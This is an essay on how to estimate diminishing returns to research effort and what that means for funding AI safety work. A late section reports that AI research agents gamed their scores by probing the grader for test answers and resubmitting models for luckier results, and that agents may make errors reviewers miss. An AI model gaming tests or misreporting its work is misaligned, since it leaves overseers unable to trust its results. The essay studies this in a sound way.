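Companies pay to train an AI model once and can then run many copies that all start with the same knowledge. The burden of knowledge would raise the cost of training, but this cost would not grow with the number of copies. The millionth copy would also be as able as the first. If recruitment has lowered γ for American TFP from 0.42 to 0.32, then γ might be 0.42 for AI researchers of constant ability. In that case, a hundredfold increase in cumulative effort would raise TFP 6.9-fold instead of 4.4-fold. Fishing out would remain, unless AI found new methods that reopened old fields.

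Duplication could get worse if AI models do the research. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found correlations above 0.8 between the errors that leading models from four companies made in chemistry and physics. Copies of a single model are probably even more alike. If duplication lowered λ from 0.75 to 0.5, a thousandfold increase in simultaneous researchers would speed up progress 32-fold instead of 178-fold. But copies are easier to coordinate than people, and a company could assign each one a different approach.

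So far, AI has helped much more with some stages of research than with others. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, based partly on a survey of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users.

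Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Among the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI's output. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, while biologists checking a protein's predicted function have to make the protein and test it in a living system. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

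A bottleneck of this kind would be a new cause of diminishing returns. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, and AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Another tenfold speedup in thinking adds just 9% to that speed. Returns to extra AI effort could therefore be close to zero, even in a field full of easy problems, until someone built more laboratories.

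There is less evidence that AI has widened the range of topics scientists study, as it might if it reduced the burden of knowledge. Castellacci and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.6%. The difference in output may be partly because productive scientists are more likely to use AI. The range may have narrowed because AI draws people towards subjects with plenty of data. FQxI also reports that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

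AI could make learning easier for people as well, but this seems to depend on how they use it. In two experiments cited by Castellacci and colleagues, students learned to program with or without a language model, and the two groups learned about the same amount on average. Students who asked the model for explanations understood more, while those who had it write solutions covered more material but understood less of it. Doctoral students learn largely by writing, coding and analysing data, tasks that AI increasingly does for them. A field could therefore produce more results while training fewer people who can check them.

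## Telling logarithmic, power-law and exponential curves apart

People usually have to infer the returns curve from a few decades of noisy data. Over that range, curves that later diverge widely can look almost the same.

### One record and three curves

Suppose cumulative effort in a field rises 23-fold, as American research effort did between the 1930s and the 2000s. Call the progress over that period 100 points. We can scale a logarithm, a power law with γ = 0.2 and a saturating exponential so that all three start at 0 and end at 100. We can also choose the exponential's speed so that it meets the logarithm at the midpoint on a log scale.

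| Rise in cumulative effort | Logarithm | Power law, γ = 0.2 | Saturating exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 25 | 19 | 19 |
| 4.8-fold (midpoint) | 50 | 42 | 50 |
| 10.5-fold | 75 | 69 | 83 |
| 23-fold (end of the record) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 46-fold | 122 | 132 | 102 |
| 230-fold | 173 | 226 | 102 |

Within the recorded data, the power law and the saturating exponential both stay within about 8 points of the logarithm. Over the next tenfold rise in effort, the logarithm rises 73 points, the power law 126 and the saturating exponential 2.

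The 8 points overstate the difference between the curves, because a fitted curve doesn't have to pass through the endpoints. Lowering the logarithm by 4 points would bring it within 4 points of the power law throughout the record.

Statisticians know this problem from probability distributions. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws, including city populations and wildfire sizes. A power law was plausible for 17 of them but convincing for only one, the frequencies of words in English text. A log-normal distribution remained possible for all but one of the 24. In simulations, samples of 100 points from a log-normal or exponential distribution usually passed as power laws, and few annual records of research have that many points.

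The same confusion affects models of problem difficulty. If difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, γ stays constant as effort grows, but if it follows a log-normal distribution, γ falls.

### Two ways to estimate the exponent

For American TFP, dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of effort gives an exponent γ of 0.38. But this method assumes a power law that starts from zero, so it gives 0.38 for any path with the same start and end points, including a logarithmic one.

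The other method is to measure the bend in the curve. γ is above zero if each doubling of effort brings a bigger gain than the last, and below zero if the gains shrink. Only the bend can show that the level itself grows logarithmically, but it is much harder to measure than a growth rate.

### What distorts the estimate

A record with few doublings of effort contains very little bend. If effort rises by a factor F, a power law with a small γ is below the logarithm at the midpoint by a share of the total rise of about

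γ × ln F / 8

If a logarithmic and a power-law curve share the same endpoints, the largest gap between them is 8% of the total rise in progress for γ = 0.2 and a 23-fold rise in effort. For a twofold rise in effort, like that in the broad count of wheat research, the gap is 1.7%, which a single bad harvest could hide. Progress also rises less over one doubling, so errors of the same size matter more. With the same number of observations, the interval for γ would be about 20 times as wide as after a 23-fold rise. The estimate of γ isn't biased in either direction, but almost any value would fit the data.

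Erdil and colleagues point out that estimating their growth equation requires at least four data points, even with the simplest kind of random error. An estimate from so few points would be useless unless the errors were tiny.

Errors that persist from year to year make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose we have 70 annual figures over the 23-fold rise, each typically wrong by 5 points, and the bend gives a γ of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.3, which rules out a logarithm. If 80% of each year's error carries over to the next, the 70 figures contain about as much information as eight independent ones, and the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5.

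Spurious fits are a common problem with experience curves, because two series with strong trends can appear closely related even if neither affects the other. When Lafond and colleagues related the level of cost to the level of cumulative production, a standard check indicated that the fit might be spurious for about half of their 51 technologies. They therefore related yearly changes in cost to yearly changes in production. In the wartime study by Lafond and colleagues, the same switch lowered the exponent for labour from 0.33 to 0.25.

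How an analyst models luck can also substantially change estimates of λ and β. Erdil and colleagues found this when they compared a model in which each unit of research has its own luck with one in which all research done at the same time shares the same luck.

Smooth growth in effort also makes anything else that improves steadily over time look like a return to effort. Suppose effort grows by 5% a year with a true γ of 0.2, and discoveries in other fields add 0.5% a year to progress. Progress then grows by 1.5% a year, and dividing that by the growth rate of effort gives a γ of 0.3. If progress rose by a fixed amount each year for reasons unrelated to effort, the bend would give a γ of zero and the logarithm would fit perfectly.

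Analysts can add a time trend to the equation, but the estimates are very unstable when effort and time rise together. In data that William Nordhaus analysed, adding a time trend could change the estimated effect of experience for individual products by more than a factor of ten. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Magee and others on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. This suggests that time can matter more than measured effort.

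Few records go back to the start of the research. Suppose returns are exactly logarithmic, and an analyst misses half of the effort made before the record begins. Effort then seems to have risen 45-fold instead of 23-fold, and estimating γ from the bend gives about 0.15. If the analyst instead assumes twice the true early effort, the estimate is about −0.2. Dividing growth rates has the opposite bias, so missing half of the early effort would lower the TFP estimate from 0.38 to 0.31.

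Effort made before the record began is usually estimated by assuming that effort had always grown at the rate seen in the record. The estimate is then the first year's effort divided by that growth rate. For slow-growing series, this assumption can affect the result more than the data do. In Lafond and colleagues' data, milk production grew by 0.8% a year, so the method adds about 125 times the first year's production to the cumulative total. They estimate an exponent of 2.6, but counting only recorded production would give about 0.3.

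Delays between research and its results, like those in crop research, matter most when the growth rate of effort changes. Suppose a field has logarithmic returns and a 20-year delay, and its effort levels off after growing by 5% a year for a long time. For the next 20 years, progress continues at a constant rate because it comes from research done while effort was still growing. Cumulative effort now rises at a constant rate too, so each unit of effort seems to bring the same progress, and γ appears to be one. This could explain why corn yields kept rising steadily between 1980 and 2008, when research was roughly level by Clancy's count.

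In the wartime study, however, replacing experience with its value in an earlier month gave similar results.

### When an average hides the real curves

Suppose four subfields receive equal effort and each follows a saturating exponential, approaching its ceiling a quarter as fast as the one before. Once the fastest has made 63% of its possible progress, the next five doublings of effort raise average progress across the four by 12, 12, 12, 11 and 11 percentage points.

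The fitted γ is about zero, although none of the subfields has logarithmic returns. The next three doublings add only 9, 6 and 3 points, because by then even the slowest subfield is approaching its ceiling.

Combining power laws can push γ the other way, because the subfields with the highest exponents come to make up most of the total. If two subfields start at the same level with exponents of 0.1 and 0.6, the exponent for their total rises from 0.35 to about 0.55 as effort grows a hundredfold.

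Psychologists studying how practice makes people faster at a task initially favoured a power law. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that this curve came from averaging people whose individual improvement was closer to exponential. Evans, Brown and colleagues compared the candidate laws in *Refining the Law of Practice* (2023), allowing for the fact that more flexible curves can fit noise better. In a clear majority of the kinds of task they examined, the results supported a "delayed" exponential, in which people improve slowly at first.

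An average curve can still be right for someone funding a whole field, as long as each subfield's share of the money stays the same. It is a poor guide to what more money for one subfield would achieve.

### Scales that only give an order

All these calculations assume that a point of progress means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Many measures of progress are only ordinal, meaning they rank results without fixing the distances between them. A student who scores 60% on an exam has done better than one who scores 40%, but the difference in their ability need not equal the difference between students who score 60% and 80%.

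An ordinal scale cannot determine the shape of a returns curve. Suppose three panels of experts rate a field at the start and after each of three doublings of effort, and all agree that it improved every time. Their ratings would still not show whether progress was logarithmic, power-law or exponential.

| Panel | Start | After one doubling | After two | After three | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
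| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | −1 |

Panel B's ratings are a stretched version of Panel A's, and Panel C's are a squeezed version. Without some reason to prefer one panel's spacing, the same history fits constant returns, logarithmic returns or a ceiling. More data would not help, because the ratings have the same order in all three panels, and order is all an ordinal scale records.

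The spacing has to come from outside the ratings. A funder who would pay the same amount for each of Panel A's steps has a reason to use that scale. Erdil and colleagues similarly have to choose whether to use a measure of efficiency, its logarithm or its exponential in their growth equation. They recommend the version that should eventually grow exponentially if research effort does. That choice suits the equation, but it assumes a power law, so it cannot show that a logarithm is wrong.

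Even a scale with a proper unit can depend on how economists construct it. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of Chinese TFP growth since 1978, one of 3.6% a year and one close to zero. They differ largely because the second uses a GDP series with higher output in 1978. Dividing each estimate by the growth of research effort would give a substantial γ for the first and a γ near zero for the second, even with a perfect measure of effort.

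### What helps

Forecasting data left out of the fit is a better test than closeness of fit, because extra parameters always let a curve follow past data more closely. In the example with three curves, one more doubling of effort would add 22 points under the logarithm, 32 under the power law and 2 under the saturating exponential. If a typical error is 5 points, the result would probably rule out the saturating exponential but might not separate the other two. American research effort would take about 16 years to double at its past growth rate.

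The test period has to include enough new effort to tell the curves apart. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a study in which Zhang and others fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within their forecast range. But if chip research kept growing at its earlier rate, effort rose by only about 30% in those four years, so the forecast's success is weak evidence about returns to effort.

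Outside shocks to effort help separate its effect from that of time. Allowing for a time trend makes the standard error of the exponent about seven times as large if the logarithm of effort has a correlation of 0.99 with time, but only 1.7 times as large if the correlation is 0.8. In the wartime data of Lafond and colleagues, the correlation between experience and time was between 0.59 and 0.86.

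But a shock usually changes other things too. The government renegotiated contracts during the war to limit profits, so contractors had less reason to cut costs. Military research also grew quickly, but Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for individual products, so they could not separate its effect.

Even without a war, comparing many fields can help separate the effect of effort from that of outside improvements. Suppose effort grows by 10% a year in one field and 2% in another, while progress grows by 2.5% and 0.9%. Dividing progress growth by effort growth in each field gives a γ of 0.25 for the first and 0.45 for the second. If both fields have the same γ and benefit equally from outside improvements, then γ is the difference in progress growth (1.6 points) divided by the difference in effort growth (8 points), or 0.2. Outside improvements then account for 0.5% a year in both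 fields.

That calculation fails if γ differs between the fields, and two fields are too few to check whether it does. With dozens of fields, analysts can estimate how much γ varies and how large forecasting errors normally are. Farmer and Lafond took forecasting errors for 53 technologies and adjusted them for each technology's volatility and how far ahead each forecast was made. The adjusted errors all followed roughly the same distribution, so an analyst can tell whether a new error is unusually large.

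Even with these methods, a single field's data will often not be enough to tell the curves apart, and analysts should be free to conclude that they don't know. Clauset and colleagues often confused power laws with log-normals in samples of moderate size when they always chose the better-fitting distribution. Allowing a verdict of "undecided" cut their mistakes to a few per thousand.

For a returns curve, this means reporting an interval for γ instead of choosing one type of curve. With the correlated errors in the earlier example, the interval was −0.1 to 0.5. Across that interval, the next tenfold rise in effort would add between 56 and 273 points, and the marginal return would fall to between 8% and 32% of its old value. An analyst who chose the logarithm would report single estimates of 73 points and 10%.

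## Applying these returns curves to AI safety work

People who compare causes rarely have an interval estimate for γ or any measurements of the field they care about. Most assume that γ is near zero. This assumption is hard to justify for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because the field differs from chips, crops and medicine in several ways that affect γ.

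### How the logarithm enters the formula

The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, gives a quantitative version of the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. It calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness:

good done per extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

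Suppose solving a problem would lower the risk of human extinction by 10 percentage points, 100 people work on it, and doubling their number would solve 1% of it. The extra 100 people would lower the risk by 0.1 points, so each would lower it by 0.001 points.

The intermediate terms cancel, so the formula is true for any returns curve. People assume logarithmic returns when they give the same solvability score to fields of different sizes, or leave the score unchanged as a field grows. 80,000 Hours encourages this by stating that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically". Its scores rise by two points for each factor of ten, so a field that grows from 100 people to 1,000 loses two points for neglectedness. If γ is 0.5 and cumulative effort has also grown tenfold, each doubling now achieves about three times as much, so the field should gain one point for solvability, which cancels half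 the loss.

The shape of the returns curve also depends on the definition of solvability. 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the *remaining* problem a doubling of effort would solve, but its scoring table refers to the whole problem. Returns are logarithmic if each doubling solves 10% of the whole, whereas γ is about −0.15 if each solves 10% of what remains. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives a similar three-factor formula from uncertainty about how hard a problem is, which gives tractability a mathematical meaning.

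Neglectedness scores use annual spending or current staff, while the logarithmic law uses cumulative effort. If a field has long grown by 50% a year, its past effort equals about two and a half years of work at today's rate. For a field of the same size that has long grown by 5% a year, it equals about twenty years of work. The two fields get the same neglectedness score, but under logarithmic returns, the faster-growing field's marginal return is about eight times as high.

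### How much the exponent changes an allocation

The table shows how two typical decisions depend on γ. The middle columns compare the marginal return in a large field with that in a small one, assuming the fields differ only in past effort. The last column shows the best split of a fixed amount of effort between two new causes, where a unit of effort is worth three times as much in the first as in the second if both have received equal amounts. The best split equalises their marginal returns, so the ratio of effort in the first to effort in the second is 3^(1/(1−γ)).

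| γ | Marginal return with 10 times the past effort | Marginal return with 100 times the past effort | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 68/32 |
| 0 (logarithmic) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 75/25 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 83/17 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 90/10 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 97/3 |

A funder who chooses the wrong split loses less value than the last column suggests. A 75/25 split gets 98% of the value of the best split if the true γ is 0.5, and 94% if it is 0.7. The causes have similar marginal returns near the best split, so moving some money between them changes the total value little.

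An error matters more to a donor choosing between two existing fields of very different sizes. Suppose one field is four times as important as the other and has had ten times the effort. Under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does 0.4 times as much good in the larger field as in the smaller one. With γ = 0.7 it does twice as much, so a donor who assumed logarithmic returns would pick the smaller field and do half as much good as possible.

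Critics of the framework have another objection that applies even if returns are exactly logarithmic. Other funders also look for good opportunities, and if they were well informed and shared the donor's values, they would move money until every funded cause had the same marginal return. A cause with ten times the money would then have it because it was more important or more tractable, and neglectedness would not predict marginal returns.

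Real funders are neither that well informed nor that like-minded, so neglectedness still has some predictive value. 80,000 Hours accepts that it is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons, such as giving little weight to future generations. That seems right, so a donor should ask why a field is small before treating its size as a reason to fund it.

### When to spend on AI risk

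The logarithm also affects choices within AI safety. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived 20 to 70 years later. With logarithmic returns, the marginal chance of success is inversely proportional to the total work that people will do before they need a solution. The value of work on early AI relative to late AI is therefore the product of three ratios:

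- how likely early AI is compared with late AI (0.22)
- how relevant today's work is to each scenario (1.5)
- how much more work people will eventually do if AI comes late (10)

The numbers are median guesses from small groups of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Multiplying the numbers gives 3.3, so work on early AI looked about three times as valuable even though early AI seemed much less likely.

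With a power law, the last factor is 10^(1−γ). The product falls to 1.65 for γ = 0.3 and 1.04 for γ = 0.5. When γ exceeds about 0.52, the product drops below 1 and the conclusion reverses.

Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work today attracts more work later, so a 1% increase in past effort keeps the total 1% higher from then on. If returns are logarithmic, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives. The comparison then depends on a different ratio, that of past work on late AI to past work on early AI. The median guess for this ratio was 3, which makes work on early AI 0.66 times as valuable as work on late AI. With γ = 0.5, a 1% increase is worth more when the total is larger, so the relative value of work on early AI falls to 0.21.

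Few people would now use the 2015 guess about likelihood. The think tank IFP concluded in 2026 that there is empirical evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this automation would accelerate AI. If early and late AI were equally likely, the first model would favour work on early AI for any γ up to one. The advantage would be 15-fold under a logarithm and about fivefold with γ = 0.5.

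### A young field with an uncertain starting point

The evidence on mature fields may not transfer to AI safety, partly because AI safety is new. In a young field, the estimate of past effort can matter more than γ. Suppose a funder is considering 1,000 researcher-years of new work. If the field has already had 1,000, the new work doubles the total. If earlier work on software reliability, security and machine learning also counts, the past total might be 10,000, and the new work adds 10%. Under logarithmic returns, the new work produces seven times as much progress in the first case as in the second. With γ = 0.5, it produces 2.7 times as much.

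γ is probably higher in new fields. In nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, the number of first-rate contributors initially grew with the square root of the workforce, and cancer research had a γ above one for about a decade. When Cotton-Barratt stated the law, he warned that it works less well near the start of a field. These precedents suggest that an early γ of 0.5 or more would not be surprising for AI safety. However, they come from fields that went on to succeed, and people seldom write histories of fields that failed early.

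### A deadline

A method for controlling a dangerous AI system may be worth nothing if it arrives after someone has built the system, whereas a cure for a disease is still valuable if it arrives ten years late. The value of extra safety work therefore depends on how much it raises the chance of success by a certain date, rather than on how much sooner it produces an inevitable solution.

A short deadline does not change the long-run γ, but it makes the duplication parameter λ much more important, because people may have to do a lot of work in parallel. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes how much time for safety work there might be under different levels of political will. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, while a leading company acting alone might have two to nine months.

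Doing ten years of work in six months takes 20 times as many researchers if they never duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.75 it takes 54 times as many, and with λ = 0.5 it takes 400 times as many. Some work also has to happen in order, and extra researchers can't speed that up. Estimates of γ from steady growth are too optimistic for this or any other rapid expansion.

### Problems that need a complete solution

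Work on some safety problems may bring almost no benefit until the problem is completely solved. Critics point out that returns can then increase with effort, as they can when a project has large start-up costs or becomes more useful as more people join. A funder who always backs the project with the highest marginal return would never start such a project, even if it would do the most good once finished. The best policy might be to fund one project fully and others not at all.

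The main reply is that uncertainty about a problem's difficulty smooths the curve of expected returns, as in the log-uniform model of a single problem. 80,000 Hours adds that increasing returns are more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem area.

The reply works for a single problem, but safety may require several solutions at once. Suppose there are three independent problems, each with a difficulty spread log-uniformly between 1 and 1,000,000 units, and a good outcome requires solving all of them. The table shows how much the next doubling of effort on every problem adds to the chance of a good outcome. The last column shows the same figure if solving any one problem is enough.

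| Effort so far on each problem | One problem | All three needed | Any one of three is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 5.0 points | 1.9 points | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 units | 5.0 points | 4.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 10,000 units | 5.0 points | 7.2 points | 1.4 points |

γ is about 0.3 when all three solutions are necessary and about −0.3 when any one will do. So whether safety depends on every part working, or has several independent safeguards, can move γ as much as many of the empirical disputes about other fields.

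### Help from general AI research

AI companies want models that follow instructions and do not break things, so some of their ordinary research also helps with safety. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort. It recommends counting only direct effort and lowering the solvability score to compensate, because others will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

That adjustment works for the next doubling but not for the ones after it. Suppose a field has had 1 unit of direct effort and 9 units of useful indirect effort, and returns to the total of 10 are logarithmic. Doubling direct effort raises the total by 10%, the next doubling by 18%, and the one after by 31%. Each doubling therefore yields more than the last, and γ for direct effort starts at about 0.8. Dedicated safety work is less valuable per unit because of the indirect effort, but its returns also diminish more slowly.

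The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes indirect effort in a model of how an AI company should divide its computing power. The speed at which the company learns about safety, relative to its speed when 5% of compute goes to safety, is

½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

where s is the share of compute spent on safety. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from activities such as studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share raises the speed of learning by only 21%, and quadrupling it by 50%. The two halves are assumptions rather than measurements.

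Like spillovers in chip research, fast-growing indirect effort would also make γ look too high to anyone who counted only safety staff.

### Problems that change as models improve

Corn breeders have to keep replacing varieties as pests evolve. Safety researchers may face a faster version of this problem, because a method that works on one model may fail on a more capable one. Some failures may be too minor to study in today's models but become dangerous in later ones.

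If knowledge goes out of date, the right input is a knowledge stock, as in farm research, rather than cumulative effort. If a third of what researchers know stopped being useful each year, a field with constant effort would stop progressing once its stock equalled three years of work. An estimate of γ based on safety levels would then be too low, as it is with crop yields.

Better models can also help. Some training methods that fail on small models may work on larger ones, and researchers can observe behaviour that earlier models couldn't produce. Each new generation of models could open up new discoveries, as the telescope did in astronomy. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so this difference makes γ less certain without clearly raising or lowering it.

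### No agreed measure of progress

None of these adjustments can give a value of γ unless people agree on what counts as a unit of progress. Anthropic calls it "enormously challenging" to measure the success of alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to act as their developers intend. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that there is no agreed method for evaluating even loss of control, the outcome many safety researchers most want to prevent.

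The probability of catastrophe is the natural unit for a donor, but γ still depends on how that probability is expressed. Suppose successive doublings of effort reduce the risk from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%. The gain in percentage points halves with each doubling, so γ is −1. If progress is instead measured in halvings of risk, each doubling adds the same amount and returns are logarithmic. A donor who wants to know how many lives an extra researcher is likely to save should use percentage points.

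The marginal comparison requires measuring progress in percentage points of catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore use test scores, but the relationship between a test score and the risk of catastrophe could have almost any shape. This is a more serious problem than an uncertain exponent, because there is no curve to estimate without a unit, while a wrong exponent still gives a forecast that is off by some factor.

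### Other curves for AI risk

Economists who model spending on AI risk have mostly not used a logarithm. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a saturating exponential. If x is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk each year, the risk of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and the constant a measures how effective spending is. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. With ten years to spend before the risk arrives, a is 6.9.

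Jones finds that the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation puts no value on future generations. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

At low spending, this curve is almost a straight line. Raising spending from 0.01% of GDP to 0.1% lowers the marginal return by less than 1%, compared with 90% for a logarithm. At high spending, the marginal return falls faster than a logarithm's. Raising spending from 10% of GDP to 50% lowers it by 94%, compared with 80% for a logarithm. Because returns barely diminish at low spending, someone who used Jones's curve would see little reason to prefer AI safety for being neglected.

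The choice of curve also decides whether spending nothing can ever be best. With a logarithm or a power law with γ below one, counted from zero effort, the first dollar is infinitely valuable, so some spending is always worthwhile. In Jones's model the first dollar has a limited value, and spending nothing is best if

(share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove) × (years available) × (willingness to pay) < 1

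Willingness to pay is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, expressed in years of GDP. In the main case it is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, the optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small or hard to reduce.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, compares a future with AI risk to one in which society has removed the risk by giving up part of its consumption every year, so it doesn't have to choose a returns curve. Even with a very low estimate of the risk, society would be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption. This shows how valuable complete safety would be, but not how much one more researcher would contribute to it.

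Gan combines two curves. Because of the square root in the learning formula, each extra unit of compute used at a given time produces less knowledge than the one before. Knowledge then lowers the danger exponentially, with each unit removing the same share of the remaining danger. Earlier discoveries do not make later ones harder, so the model has no fishing-out effect. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period of rapid AI progress, and the company spends the freed compute on safety, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

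None of these papers estimates its curve from data on safety research. Jones tries effectiveness values from almost zero to almost complete, and Gan fits the model to one group's judgments. The papers show what follows if a given curve is assumed, but they do not show that a saturating exponential describes safety work better than a logarithm.

### Experiments with automated researchers

The best direct evidence comes from AI agents that do alignment research, because their hours and costs are recorded. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

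Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

Any estimate of γ from these figures depends almost entirely on how many hours of earlier work are counted, because the agents started from methods that people had already developed. If that work counts as 100 hours, total effort rose ninefold while the score rose 4.2-fold, and the ratio of their logarithms gives a γ of about 0.7. If it counts as 1,000 hours, γ is about 2.4. In either case, γ would soon fall sharply, because the next 800 hours could add at most 0.03 to the score.

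The gain also failed to carry over to a larger system. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training setup, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they did not adapt the method well enough. Still, the return to that method was about zero when measured by how much it helped a real product.

A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents work on reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents trained small models and tried to raise the models' scores on several safety tests at once without making them less capable. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

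For seven of these behaviours, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, each working on one behaviour for up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas.

The agents' progress charts show the best score so far, which rises quickly and then flattens. Diminishing returns would produce this shape, but chance alone would produce a similar one. The agents tried roughly 150 methods. If all of them were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the best score would typically be about 2.6 standard errors too high, and the record would rise more and more slowly as the agents tried more methods. The unseen test shows that the improvements were real, but the shape of the charts is poor evidence about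 γ.

The experiments gave conflicting results on duplication. In April, agents that were given different research directions improved faster and finished higher than agents that chose their own, which soon converged on a few approaches. In August, giving five agents different human ideas to start from made no difference. One possible reason is that the August agents all began with a shared literature survey.

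Cost may matter more than the exponent. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. The April figure, which includes the cost of training models, was $22. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, the $4 rate would let the same budget buy about 37 times as much effort, or five more doublings. With logarithmic returns, that would add as much progress as going from 100 researchers to more than 3,000.

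This applies only to problems with a measurable score. Chen and colleagues warn that nobody has tests for unknown or rare failures, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Experiments on those late failures would take far longer than the 30 minutes of training used here, and safety might improve more slowly than capability. Cheap agents could quickly exhaust the measurable problems and leave the field with the slow ones, which would lower γ.

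Agents also find ways to raise a score without doing the research. In April, some of them worked out the correct test answers by submitting slightly different predictions and checking how the score changed. In August, monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier result.

Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem. Bowkis, Buhl and Pfau (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents trained to satisfy reviewers will tend to make the errors reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents built on the same model may also make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a result is correct than agreement between people. Measured progress could then keep rising with effort while actual safety did not improve.

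### What experts expect from more effort

Expert judgment could fill some of the gaps, but experts have rarely answered the question that matters for γ. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if development runs at full speed and 40% if developers must show their systems are safe. Gan treats the 40% as the risk with a 12-month pause. Jones considers it plausible that spending 1% more would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. Surveys that ask for the chance of disaster from too little safety research compare today's effort with a larger, unspecified amount.

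A logarithm, a power law and a saturating exponential all fit two levels of risk, or a slope at one point, equally well. Estimating γ takes at least three levels, such as the risk with today's total effort, twice as much and four times as much. If an expert estimated these risks at 20%, 18% and 16%, γ would be zero. If the last estimate were 15%, γ would be about 0.6, so changing one guess by one percentage point would move γ across most of the range in dispute.
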